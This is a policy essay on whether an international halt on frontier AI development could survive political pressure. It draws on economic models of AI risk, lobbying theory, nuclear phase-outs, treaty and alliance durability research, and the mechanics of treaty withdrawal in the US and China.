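In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. If a year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

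*v* < *g*/δ

For Americans today, *v* is about 6, because economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Jones sets *g* at 10%, a high figure that favors using AI. If δ is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, and people should stop using advanced AI immediately. If δ is 1%, the ratio is 10, and they should continue until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

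How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The best choice is then to use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When risk aversion is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. The best choice is then to use AI for 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

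A second model treats the danger as a single gamble at the moment people adopt the technology. Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If risk aversion is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does. Well-being has an upper limit, so extra wealth soon adds little to it, whereas extra years of life and the risk of dying are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

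In the model, a halt could also become easier to keep as people grow richer. If consumption grew by an ordinary 2% a year under a halt, *v* would reach 10 after about twenty-three years for people with risk aversion of 2. By then they should refuse a gamble that had been worth taking for 4.5 years when the halt began, because they would have more to lose and less use for extra money. With risk aversion of 1, twenty-five years of such growth would raise *v* only to about 6.5, and the gamble would remain attractive.

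Jones calls his values for the annual risk "completely made up". He also leaves out any safety research that people could do while waiting. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include safety progress during a pause. He corrected an error in the code in 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Bostrom's argument for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the point about longer lives much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building ASI to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today, who have about forty years left on average. If ASI cured aging and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching ASI immediately instead of never would therefore increase their life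 expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97%. If ASI added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Governments could also wait while researchers made ASI safer. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for people who discount the future by 3% a year:

| Yearly fall in the risk | 20% risk if launched today | 50% risk | 80% risk |
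|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

A halt of twenty to thirty years would benefit people alive today only if the danger were high and research reduced it slowly, and MIRI believes roughly that both conditions hold. In many of his scenarios, Bostrom favors moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers could learn much more by studying the actual system.

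His mortality assumption makes waiting look worse than it is. He gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, so nearly half of the people now alive would die during a twenty-five-year halt. Without discounting, even a halt that removed all the danger would increase their life expectancy only if the initial risk was above about 45%. But the world's population is young, and judging by UN projections, only about a quarter of people alive today are likely to die in that time, which would lower the threshold to roughly 25%.

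Other objections concern what the argument leaves out. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, rejects it as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that it assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems and is almost irrelevant to policy. People also care about their children's futures and whether the world continues, which a count of their own remaining years misses. The reply was that the interests of existing people can be one part of a fuller view and are worth studying separately. Bostrom says that anyone choosing a date would have to consider much else, including future generations.

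Politicians answer mainly to people who are alive and can vote. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor should want ASI sooner than people who are young, healthy and comfortable. Patients with fatal diseases could become some of the most sympathetic opponents of a halt. Better medicine might reduce the pressure to end a halt. If narrow AI helped researchers slow aging, people could wait much longer for ASI, and Bostrom gives an example in which a fifty-year delay would make sense.

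### Who would lobby against a halt

The companies that build frontier models would lose the most, along with chipmakers, data center builders and their investors. Generals would add military arguments for leaving the halt. Everyone else would share its main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, and much of that benefit would go to people in other countries and people not yet born.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose that a halt costs ten companies $100 billion a year in profits, and that 340 million Americans value the added safety at $300 billion a year. Each company loses $10 billion a year, so it could profit from spending hundreds of millions to end the halt. Each citizen gains about $900 a year, and one citizen's letter to Congress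 changes almost nothing. The companies could therefore get the halt ended even though citizens value it at three times what it costs the companies.

AI companies already lobby in this way, though they do not always win. In 2025 they backed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate removed from a spending bill by 99 to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Reporter.gr, a Greek news site citing CNBC, called the order a victory for OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also reported that AI companies were opening offices near the Capitol and campaigning through a political fund with at least $100 million for the 2026 elections.

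Personal access can matter as much as money, but it can disappear quickly. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had an outsized role in shaping the White House's AI policy, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

Trump often describes AI rules in terms of what companies would lose. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he did not want to govern AI jointly with China for that reason. In November 2026 he was more open to cooperation, telling Fox News he would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, The Epoch Times). Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026), covering the same interview for Reuters, reported that he and Xi both favored moderate regulation for safety. A halt would almost certainly cause losses on the scale Trump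 said he would not accept, because investors value AI companies largely for what they expect future models to earn.

### Whether voters would notice

Most of the growth lost to a halt would be hard for voters to see. People notice when their pay falls or a factory closes, but they have little reason to notice that something was never invented. If incomes kept rising by 2% a year, few voters would know that incomes could have risen by 3% without the halt.

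After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's productivity growth nearly stopped, and a decade later output per hour was almost a fifth below its earlier trend. Voters were angry about stagnant wages and poor public services, but they blamed everything from austerity to immigration. This suggests that growth forgone under a halt would become a political problem mainly if living standards stopped rising, and even then voters might not connect the problem with the halt. Finance ministries would notice the lost growth sooner, especially in aging countries that were counting on AI to help pay for pensions.

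Early in a halt, by contrast, people would lose things they already had. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that AI investment did much to sustain American demand in the first three quarters of 2025, although it added less to growth than one would expect from the headline spending, because the country imports much of the hardware. Construction workers would lose jobs when data center projects stopped, and savers would lose money if AI shares fell. A halt could therefore face strong opposition in its first years, even though the lost growth would still be small.

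### Whether the lobby would shrink

If a halt survived those years, some of its opponents might disappear. Investors would write off their losses, engineers would move to other work, and companies that existed only to build frontier models would close or switch to other products. Some businesses might come to like the halt. A company that sold a permitted model, for example, would no longer have to spend billions every year to keep up with its rivals.

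But the MIRI draft would leave many AI companies with customers, money and chips. They could keep lobbying, perhaps for small exemptions rather than an end to the halt. And if leaving the halt became more profitable over time, new companies and investors could replace the old ones.

### Sweden's nuclear phase-out

Sweden and Germany decided to give up nuclear power, another valuable technology that many people feared. Sweden held a referendum in March 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and all three options on the ballot would eventually phase out nuclear power. Parliament then decided to expand from six running reactors to twelve, build no more, and close them all by 2010.

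Sweden found it hard to close its nuclear reactors. In 1988 the government planned to shut two in the mid-1990s, but it dropped the plan in 1991 amid warnings about electricity prices and industrial jobs. In 1997 parliament gave up the 2010 deadline for closing them all. The phase-out policy closed only two reactors, both at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones, and in 2023 the government announced plans for the equivalent of ten large new reactors by 2045.

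The ban on building more reactors did much better. It lasted thirty years, and no new reactor has started up in Sweden since 1985. From 1987 to 2006, the law also prohibited companies from planning new reactors or calculating their costs, a restriction a little like the MIRI draft's limits on research. A halt on frontier AI would resemble this part of the Swedish policy because it would stop new development and leave existing systems running.

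In one respect, Sweden's ban on new reactors was easier to sustain than a halt on AI would be, because demand for new reactors was much weaker than demand for better AI is. Sweden had plenty of electricity once its twelve reactors were running, and new ones were expensive, so few companies wanted to build them. Between 2015 and 2020, the owners closed four more reactors because they were unprofitable.

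### Germany's completed exit

Germany passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. The power companies kept lobbying, and in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. The Fukushima accident followed a few months later. Merkel reversed course, and in June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The government postponed the last three closures until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

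Neither high energy prices nor public opinion stopped Germany's nuclear phase-out. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59% of Germans called it the wrong decision and 34% the right one. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly from air pollution by the coal plants that replaced the reactors. Nobody could tell which deaths these were, so the victims' families had no reason to organize.

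The companies that once fought the phase-out had also lost interest in reversing it. They had agreed in 2021 to about €2.4 billion in compensation, and had started dismantling reactors and losing trained staff. In 2025, when conservative politicians raised the idea of restarting reactors, the operators said they did not want to.

Germany's experience supports the idea that a lobby can disappear along with the equipment and skills it depends on. Sweden kept most of its reactors, and with them the companies, workers and industrial customers who wanted the reactors to stay open. The MIRI draft would leave chips and AI companies in place, which is closer to Sweden's situation. Destroying chips and compensating their owners would be closer to Germany's, but it would make the halt more expensive at the start, when opposition would already be strong.

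## Changes of leadership in democracies and autocracies

Companies and finance ministries can end a halt only by persuading whoever is in power, and over twenty-five years that would be several different people. The United States elects presidents on a fixed schedule, while China would change leaders at least once in that time, though nobody can predict when. Political scientists disagree about whether democracies or autocracies are more likely to keep a former leader's promise.

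### Two theories of democratic promises

Alexis de Tocqueville thought democracies were ill-suited to foreign policy partly because their leaders change so often, according to Rice University's *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch updated this concern in 2004, arguing that democracies are unreliable because changing majorities undo each other's bargains. Suppose a third of voters care most about AI safety, a third about jobs and a third about beating China. A government elected by the first two groups might sign a halt, and one elected by the last two might leave it, even though no voter had changed their mind.

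Kurt Gaubatz argued in 1996 that democracies keep their promises better than this suggests. An elected leader who breaks one has to face the press, the opposition and often the courts. Charles Lipson added in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that democracies debate in public, so foreign governments can judge before signing whether a promise has enough support to last. If foreign governments refuse to deal with a leader who breaks an agreement but offer to resume cooperation with a successor, voters also have a reason to punish that leader.

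Studies of military alliances offer some evidence for both sides. Gaubatz showed that alliances between democracies lasted longer than others, while Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to help their allies in a war. Both findings could be true, since an alliance can last for decades if no member ever asks the others for help.

### What happened to 304 alliances

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied how long 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989 lasted and how they ended, following them until the end of 2001. Violation, which includes open withdrawal before the scheduled end, ended 105 alliances, and renegotiation ended 75. Another 47 ran their agreed course, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and 44 were censored. The analysis used a Cox model, a kind of survival analysis that compares hazard rates without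 assuming how the hazard changes as an alliance ages.

Democratic membership reduced the hazard of violation by 55%. The paper presents this as the difference between having no democratic members and having two, but its coefficient implies a 55% reduction for each democratic member, or about 79% for two. To see what that could mean over twenty-five years, suppose that an alliance between two non-democracies has a 3.5% chance of violation each year, which roughly fits the sample's overall rate:

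| Democratic members | Yearly chance of violation | Chance of 25 years without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 41% |
| One | 1.6% | 67% |
| Two | 0.7% | 83% |

An agreement between the United States and China would belong in the middle row. The bottom row is the least certain, because only 7% of the alliances joined two democracies.

A shift in power could outweigh the benefit of having one democratic member, though not of having two. If either member's share of world power had changed by more than a tenth since the alliance began, the hazard of violation was about two and a half times as high. A significant change in either member's political institutions raised it by about 76%. Leeds and Savun counted a state as democratic only while it remained one, so their result is little evidence that a democracy will keep its commitments as it ceases to be democratic.

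Not every study finds a democratic advantage. A student thesis, *Are Democracies More or Less Likely to Abrogate Alliances?*, applied a simpler statistical model to alliances from 1816 to 1991 and found little support for existing theories. Democracies may also do well partly because they promise less. *Careful Commitments*, by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, found that in alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003, democracies allied with one another were more likely to promise to consult in a future crisis than to commit to military action in advance. The MIRI draft would require the kind of firm commitment that democracies tend to avoid.

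### When new leaders have different supporters

A change of leader may matter little if the new leader depends on the same people as the old one. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) tested this on bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. Non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance after a leader backed by a different coalition took over. In democracies, such changes made no clear difference. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll 2015) found a similar pattern in UN General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2008, which shifted more after a change of coalition in non-democracies than in democracies.

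Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, gives two reasons for this consistency. First, democratic leaders need large coalitions, so successive leaders share many supporters. Two presidents who each need about half the voters will usually have some in common, whereas two rulers who each need 5% of the population may have none. Second, democratic leaders who want to change course have to get past legislatures, courts and officials.

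*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) examined alliances, UN votes, economic sanctions and trade. It found that trade was an exception to the steadiness of democracies, because new coalitions changed trade policy in democracies as well as autocracies. Mattes describes trade as highly salient, with clear winners and losers. A halt on AI would be similar, because companies would lose profits and could identify those losses. Democracies may therefore be less steady on a halt than they are on alliances.

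In 2019, Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied a different kind of commitment, membership in international organizations, using data on 493 organizations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. Withdrawals were more closely linked to how far a state's preferences differed from other members', to earlier exits by other states, and to how democratic the membership was than to nationalism. If the same holds for a halt, a nationalist president would be less of a warning sign than a growing disagreement between the United States and the other members about the danger of ASI.

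### Why alliances are a poor guide to arms control

Allies usually share an enemy, while arms control limits competition between enemies. Leeds and Savun found that a large fall in outside threats made states more likely to end or renegotiate an alliance. Better relations with a rival should make states less likely to end or renegotiate an arms control treaty, at least when that rival is a party to it.

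Alliances also differ from a halt in what they require of governments. A government may never have to fight for its ally, but it would have to comply with a halt every day. Nonaggression pacts are the agreements most like a halt in this respect, because states promise only to refrain from something. Leeds and Savun left out alliances that contained only a nonaggression promise, because these require no active coordination and probably end for different reasons.

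The alliance data are weakest on secret cheating. To decide when an alliance ended, the researchers relied first on what governments said. If the members confirmed that the alliance was still in force, they counted it as continuing despite apparent violations. By that rule, a state that hid a forbidden AI project while praising the halt would count as a faithful member. The statistics are therefore more useful for judging the risk that a state will leave openly than the risk that it will cheat.

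### Open exit from the Paris and Iran agreements

The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice. It first joined in 2016 under Barack Obama. Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the country would leave, but members could not give notice in the agreement's first three years, and notice took another year to take effect. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost, and rejoined 107 days later under Joe Biden. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026.

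The long wait to leave the Paris Agreement lasted until near the end of Trump's first term, so the first American absence was short. The wait did less to keep American policy in line with the agreement, because Trump stopped carrying out Obama's climate target as soon as he announced the exit. The MIRI draft's twelve months' notice would give other states less protection, because a president who gave notice on the first day in office could withdraw a year later, with three years of the term left.

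The United States left the Iran nuclear deal more quickly. Iran had agreed in July 2015 to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and both sides began carrying out the main terms in January 2016. Trump had attacked the deal throughout his campaign. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. The United States had kept its side of the deal for just under twenty-eight months, and it restored all its sanctions within six months of the announcement.

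Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. When Biden tried to restore the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that a future president would not leave again, and Biden could not give one. The talks also failed over other disputes. Still, Iran had good reason to ask, since Trump won the next election. A government that expects its partner to leave an agreement has less reason to dismantle anything it would need afterward.

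Obama had made both commitments without a Senate vote, which made them easier to undo. The two parties had also disagreed about them from the start. Mattes points out that Trump was more consistent elsewhere in his first term. He complained constantly about NATO but did not leave it, partly because Congress showed overwhelming support for the alliance. Biden kept up Trump's trade war with China. Such continuity would help a halt only after both parties had accepted the halt. Until then, it could instead preserve the rivalry with China.

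### Secret cheating in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, in April 1972 and expanded its biological weapons program soon afterward. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, an organization that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons. Scientists who later left said the whole program came to employ tens of thousands of people.

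In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible for years. Much better evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American officials complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited some of the biological weapons program's sites in January 1991, but their hosts obstructed them. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged the program in 1992.

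The violation had lasted about seventeen years since the convention took effect, and twenty since its signature. It had continued under four Soviet leaders, from Leonid Brezhnev to Gorbachev. The government's policy was very stable during those years, but that policy was to violate the convention. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive biological weapons program, which Russia denies.

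Distrust helped keep the Soviet biological weapons program going. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, said he had believed that the United States was running a secret program too, until he toured former American weapons sites in December 1991. A state that would comply if others did may cheat solely because it believes a rival is cheating. Mutual inspections might have corrected that belief much earlier.

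Democracies also cheat, though the known cases are smaller. President Richard Nixon ordered the destruction of American toxin weapons in 1970, but the CIA kept about eleven grams of shellfish poison. A Senate investigation made this public in 1975. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, when the country was already a democracy.

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has formally found six states in breach of their nuclear inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six were autocracies when they committed the violations. These cases are closer to arms control than the alliance data is, but they do not prove that autocracy causes cheating, because many democracies that could have built a bomb had American protection and less need for one. A change of leadership can also expose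 a secret violation, as it did in Romania, where the government that followed the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu reported his.

### The case that America is the weaker keeper

A halt would have to survive six or seven American presidential elections. If one party opposed it, had an even chance of winning each election, and always withdrew when it won, the halt would have a 1.6% chance of surviving six elections. If a hostile president withdrew only one time in five, the chance would be 53%. Supporters would therefore gain more from making the halt acceptable to both parties than from trying to keep one party out of office.

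Mattes warns that polarization could weaken the stability found in past data, because leaders no longer need to appeal to voters in the middle. She is most concerned about each side trying to undo whatever the other has done, even if its own supporters gain nothing. An AI halt could become a target if voters came to see it as one president's achievement. Mattes also warns that the erosion of democratic norms could weaken the legislatures and courts that usually slow a leader down.

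China, by contrast, has kept some burdensome restrictions for decades. From about 1980 until the end of 2015, under four successive leaders, it limited most urban couples to one child, with some exceptions, even though many families objected. Companies that disliked a halt would be less free to campaign against it in China than in the United States. If Xi Jinping or a successor believed ASI threatened the Communist Party's survival, no election would interrupt a halt.

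### The case that China is the weaker keeper

The same lack of constraint would let a Chinese leader abandon a halt quickly. China kept strict Covid controls for almost three years, then dropped most of them in December 2022, within weeks of widespread protests. In 2018 its legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, and Xi now has no publicly known successor. The party could restrain a new leader, but it might also spend the first years of a succession in a power struggle that outsiders could barely follow.

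Research on changing coalitions may overstate the danger of an ordinary succession. Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi all came from the same party and relied on many of the same institutions. But within a month of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, his closest allies were in prison, and a few years later Deng Xiaoping had reversed much of his economic policy. China would probably go through only one or two successions during a halt, compared with six or seven American elections. Each succession could therefore be more dangerous than an election without making China the riskier partner overall. For example, two successions that each had a 27% chance of ending the halt would be about as dangerous as six elections with a 10% chance each.

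In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China also promised to preserve Hong Kong's legal system and way of life for the fifty years to 2047. Britain declared China in continuing breach in 2021, after Beijing had imposed a national security law and changed the city's elections. China denies any breach and regards Hong Kong as an internal matter. China would have more to lose by breaching an AI halt, because the United States could respond by racing to develop frontier AI, whereas Britain had no realistic way to enforce the treaty.

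The larger problem with China would be secrecy. Chinese journalists could not safely investigate a hidden military project, and no independent legislature could hold hearings on one. The United States is therefore probably more likely to leave openly, while China is better able to cheat undetected for a long time. An open exit gives other states a chance to respond during the notice period. If MIRI is right about ASI, undetected cheating would be worse, unless a state that left openly could also build ASI before the others acted.

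### What monitoring would have to detect

In the United States, many signs that the country was about to leave the halt would be public. Candidates would say during their campaigns that they wanted to leave, as Trump did with the Iran deal. Members of Congress might cut the budget of the agency that policed the halt, and a new president might appoint critics to run it. Other governments could use the months between an election and an inauguration to bargain, but they might also prepare for a race.

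Inspectors would still have to look for secret American work. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people during the Second World War, and most members of Congress did not know they were funding it. But in early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a clue: papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He wrote to Joseph Stalin about it. During a halt, inspectors could likewise ask what happened to AI researchers who suddenly stopped publishing or moved to classified laboratories. Many would have stopped because the halt banned their work, so missing papers would be a weaker clue than in 1942.

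In China, inspectors could rely less on public debate and would need more physical evidence. They would have to look for unregistered chips, data centers that used more electricity than their declared work required, and buyers acting for the military. A nationwide inventory of chips would be especially valuable at the start, before anyone had time to hide them. Inspectors would also need access to military sites, where a Chinese government would be most likely to resist. The United States would also resist inspections of its own military sites.

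Engineers in both countries could help by reporting violations. Pasechnik gave Western governments more information than satellites had, but not until seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret AI project would risk a long prison sentence, and an American who revealed a classified one could also go to prison. A treaty could require members to protect people who report violations to the inspectors, but engineers would need to trust that later leaders would also keep that promise.

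## Binding future governments through domestic law

A leader who wants a halt to outlast a term in office can arrange things so that successors need someone else's agreement to end it. The table ranks the ways of doing this in the United States, from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Device | Who must agree to undo it |
|---|---|
| Executive pledge or order | The president |
| Executive agreement with other states | The president, unless Congress has limited withdrawal |
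| Treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate | In practice the president; disputed if Congress has forbidden withdrawal |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without the president |
| Constitutional clause | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states |
| Physical dismantling | Whoever must pay to rebuild, and wait |

A treaty is harder to make than a statute but easier to undo. Executive orders are the weakest way to bind a future government. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered AI developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. But even a constitutional clause can be repealed quickly if public opinion changes enough. The American ban on alcohol took effect in January 1920, and the country repealed it in December 1933.

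### Whether treaties outlast executive agreements

Presidents make most American agreements with other countries as executive agreements, not as treaties in the constitutional sense. They usually do so with authority from majorities in both houses of Congress, and occasionally on their own authority. International law treats treaties and both kinds of executive agreement as equally binding.

Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements lasted, using 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 in the State Department's annual list of those in force. Only 5% were treaties, and about 20% of all the agreements ended during the study. After adjusting for subject, partner country, president and Senate support, Nyarko estimated that a typical treaty had about a 14% chance of ending within the study's thirty years, compared with 40% for a typical executive agreement.

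One explanation is that a president who spends months winning over the Senate must be serious about the promise. If so, the treaty form should matter most when the Senate is hostile. Nyarko's coefficients imply that treaties had a 73% lower hazard of ending when the president had weak Senate support and a 69% lower hazard when that support was strong. The difference fits this explanation but is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary.

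The other explanation is that presidents and senators choose the treaty form for commitments they already expect to last. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that Nyarko left out how long each agreement was meant to last. In a sample of 76 American agreements, she found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four food-aid deals by 1967, each with new quantities and terms. Counting each ending as a failure would understate how long the cooperation lasted, as it would for SALT I and START I.

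Swaine points out in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list also does not record why an agreement ended. The other country may have withdrawn, for example. Swaine suggests that senators sometimes insist on a treaty when the stakes are high, and that such agreements may last longer whether or not they are treaties. The Senate, not the Soviet Union, wanted SALT II to be a treaty.

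Nyarko replies that controlling for subject hardly changed the result. Selection could explain the whole result only if differences between agreements on the same subject mattered more than differences between subjects. That is quite possible in defense, a category that can include both a mutual defense pact and a routine equipment deal. The study therefore shows that treaties last longer, but not that their form is the reason. I would not expect relabeling an AI agreement as a treaty to cut its risk of ending by two-thirds.

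The Senate vote would still be a useful test of bipartisan support. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a halt that won that many votes would start with supporters in both parties.

### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to leave one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), Congress and the president generally shared the decision to leave in the nineteenth century, but during the twentieth it became normal for presidents to decide alone.

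The Supreme Court had a chance to settle the matter in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had ended a defense treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and some of its members sued. The Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but the justices disagreed about why. Four thought the case raised a political question that judges should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell, who also voted for dismissal, thought the case had come too early because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter's decision. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to resolve the dispute.

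In 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the president to notify it at least 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies treaty, which allows observation flights. Trump's administration ignored the waiting period. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the exit on 21 May 2020 and said that formal notice would follow the next day (*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies*, 2020). Two House committee chairs objected immediately, and Arms Control Wonk (2020) noted that no other recent withdrawal had involved such a direct clash between the president and Congress.

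The administration's defense came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding. *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) concluded that the waiting period was unconstitutional because only the president may decide to leave a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was apparently the first time the executive branch had publicly claimed that Congress could not restrict withdrawal at all. Congress took no formal action in response.

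If Pompeo had notified Congress on 21 May and then waited the 120 days, the treaty's six-month notice period would have run until March 2021, and Biden could have canceled the withdrawal after taking office in January. Instead, the exit took effect on 22 November 2020. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies* (2020) warned that month that rejoining could be complex and slow. Biden had opposed the exit, but in May 2021 his administration decided not to rejoin, citing Russian violations.

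Congress went further to protect NATO membership with a 2023 law that forbids the president to leave the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law also bars federal spending on an unauthorized exit, and it appears to be the first American statute of its kind. In April 2026, Trump threatened to leave after European allies declined to help in the war with Iran. Senators from both parties replied that Congress would not allow it (Military Times, *Bipartisan group of senators vow to keep US in NATO*, 2026).

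Nobody knows whether the law would stop a president from leaving NATO. In Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, a former Office of Legal Counsel lawyer predicts that the office would tell Trump he could leave anyway. A court might be more willing to hear a challenge than in 1979, because there is now a statute to interpret. But whoever sued would need standing, which means showing a personal injury that a court could remedy, and individual members of Congress have often failed that test. An early version of the law would have let either house authorize a lawsuit, which might have solved the problem, but Congress dropped that provision.

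The NATO Shield Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would add another obstacle by making any move to withdraw lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*).

Congress could attach similar limits to an executive agreement. The law professor Oona Hathaway argued in Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) that agreements approved by both houses can bind more strongly than treaties. But the Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2018 that the president could withdraw from the NAFTA trade agreement without Congress's approval. It reasoned that Congress had "imposed no limits on his authority to withdraw", according to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*. For a halt, Congress's rules on withdrawal would probably matter more than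 the agreement's legal form.

### Where parliament must agree

In South Africa, the government cannot withdraw from such a treaty without parliament's approval. It gave notice in October 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, and in February 2017 a South African court ruled the notice unconstitutional because parliament had not approved it. The government canceled the notice the next month. It later introduced a bill to leave, but parliament never passed it.

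Parliamentary approval is much less of an obstacle to leaving a treaty when most politicians want to leave. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 in June 2025 to quit the landmine ban. A rule like South Africa's would keep one impatient leader from quitting a halt, but it would do little if the whole country was afraid of staying in.

### What domestic law can bind in China

On paper, leaving a treaty takes more agreement in China than in the United States. China's constitution gives the power to ratify and abrogate important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members. In practice, the Communist Party controls the committee, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a law or stop the party's leaders from changing one. If China wrote a halt into its constitution, other governments would learn what its current leaders wanted, but later leaders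 could still reverse it.

Chinese law can bind companies, universities and local officials. In 2019 a court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he created the first gene-edited babies, and a 2021 amendment made implanting edited human embryos a specific crime. Enforcement is harder when the forbidden work is profitable and easy to move. In 2021 China banned bitcoin mining, which, like frontier AI, uses warehouses full of computers. But researchers at Cambridge University estimated that by early 2022 about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining was taking place in China.

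### New Zealand's nuclear-free act

New Zealand has banned nuclear weapons in the country and nuclear-powered ships in its waters for 39 years, even though a simple majority in its single-chamber parliament could repeal the ban. The 1987 act provides for up to ten years in prison for serious violations.

Most of the pressure on New Zealand to drop its ban came from an ally, the United States. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because the United States would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons, and in 1986 the United States suspended its security guarantee. The conservative National Party had opposed the ban but accepted it in 1990, shortly before winning an election. In 1992 a government-appointed committee found that visits by nuclear-powered ships would be safe, but the government did not change the law. The United States eventually adapted and sent a conventionally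 powered destroyer in 2016.

New Zealand's nuclear ban lasted because a government that repealed it would have lost votes. The country also gave up fairly little, since it had no nuclear weapons and no enemy nearby. An American or Chinese government under a halt would give up a technology in which it led the world.

### Austria's nuclear ban

In November 1978, Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a nuclear power plant that the country had already built at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month.

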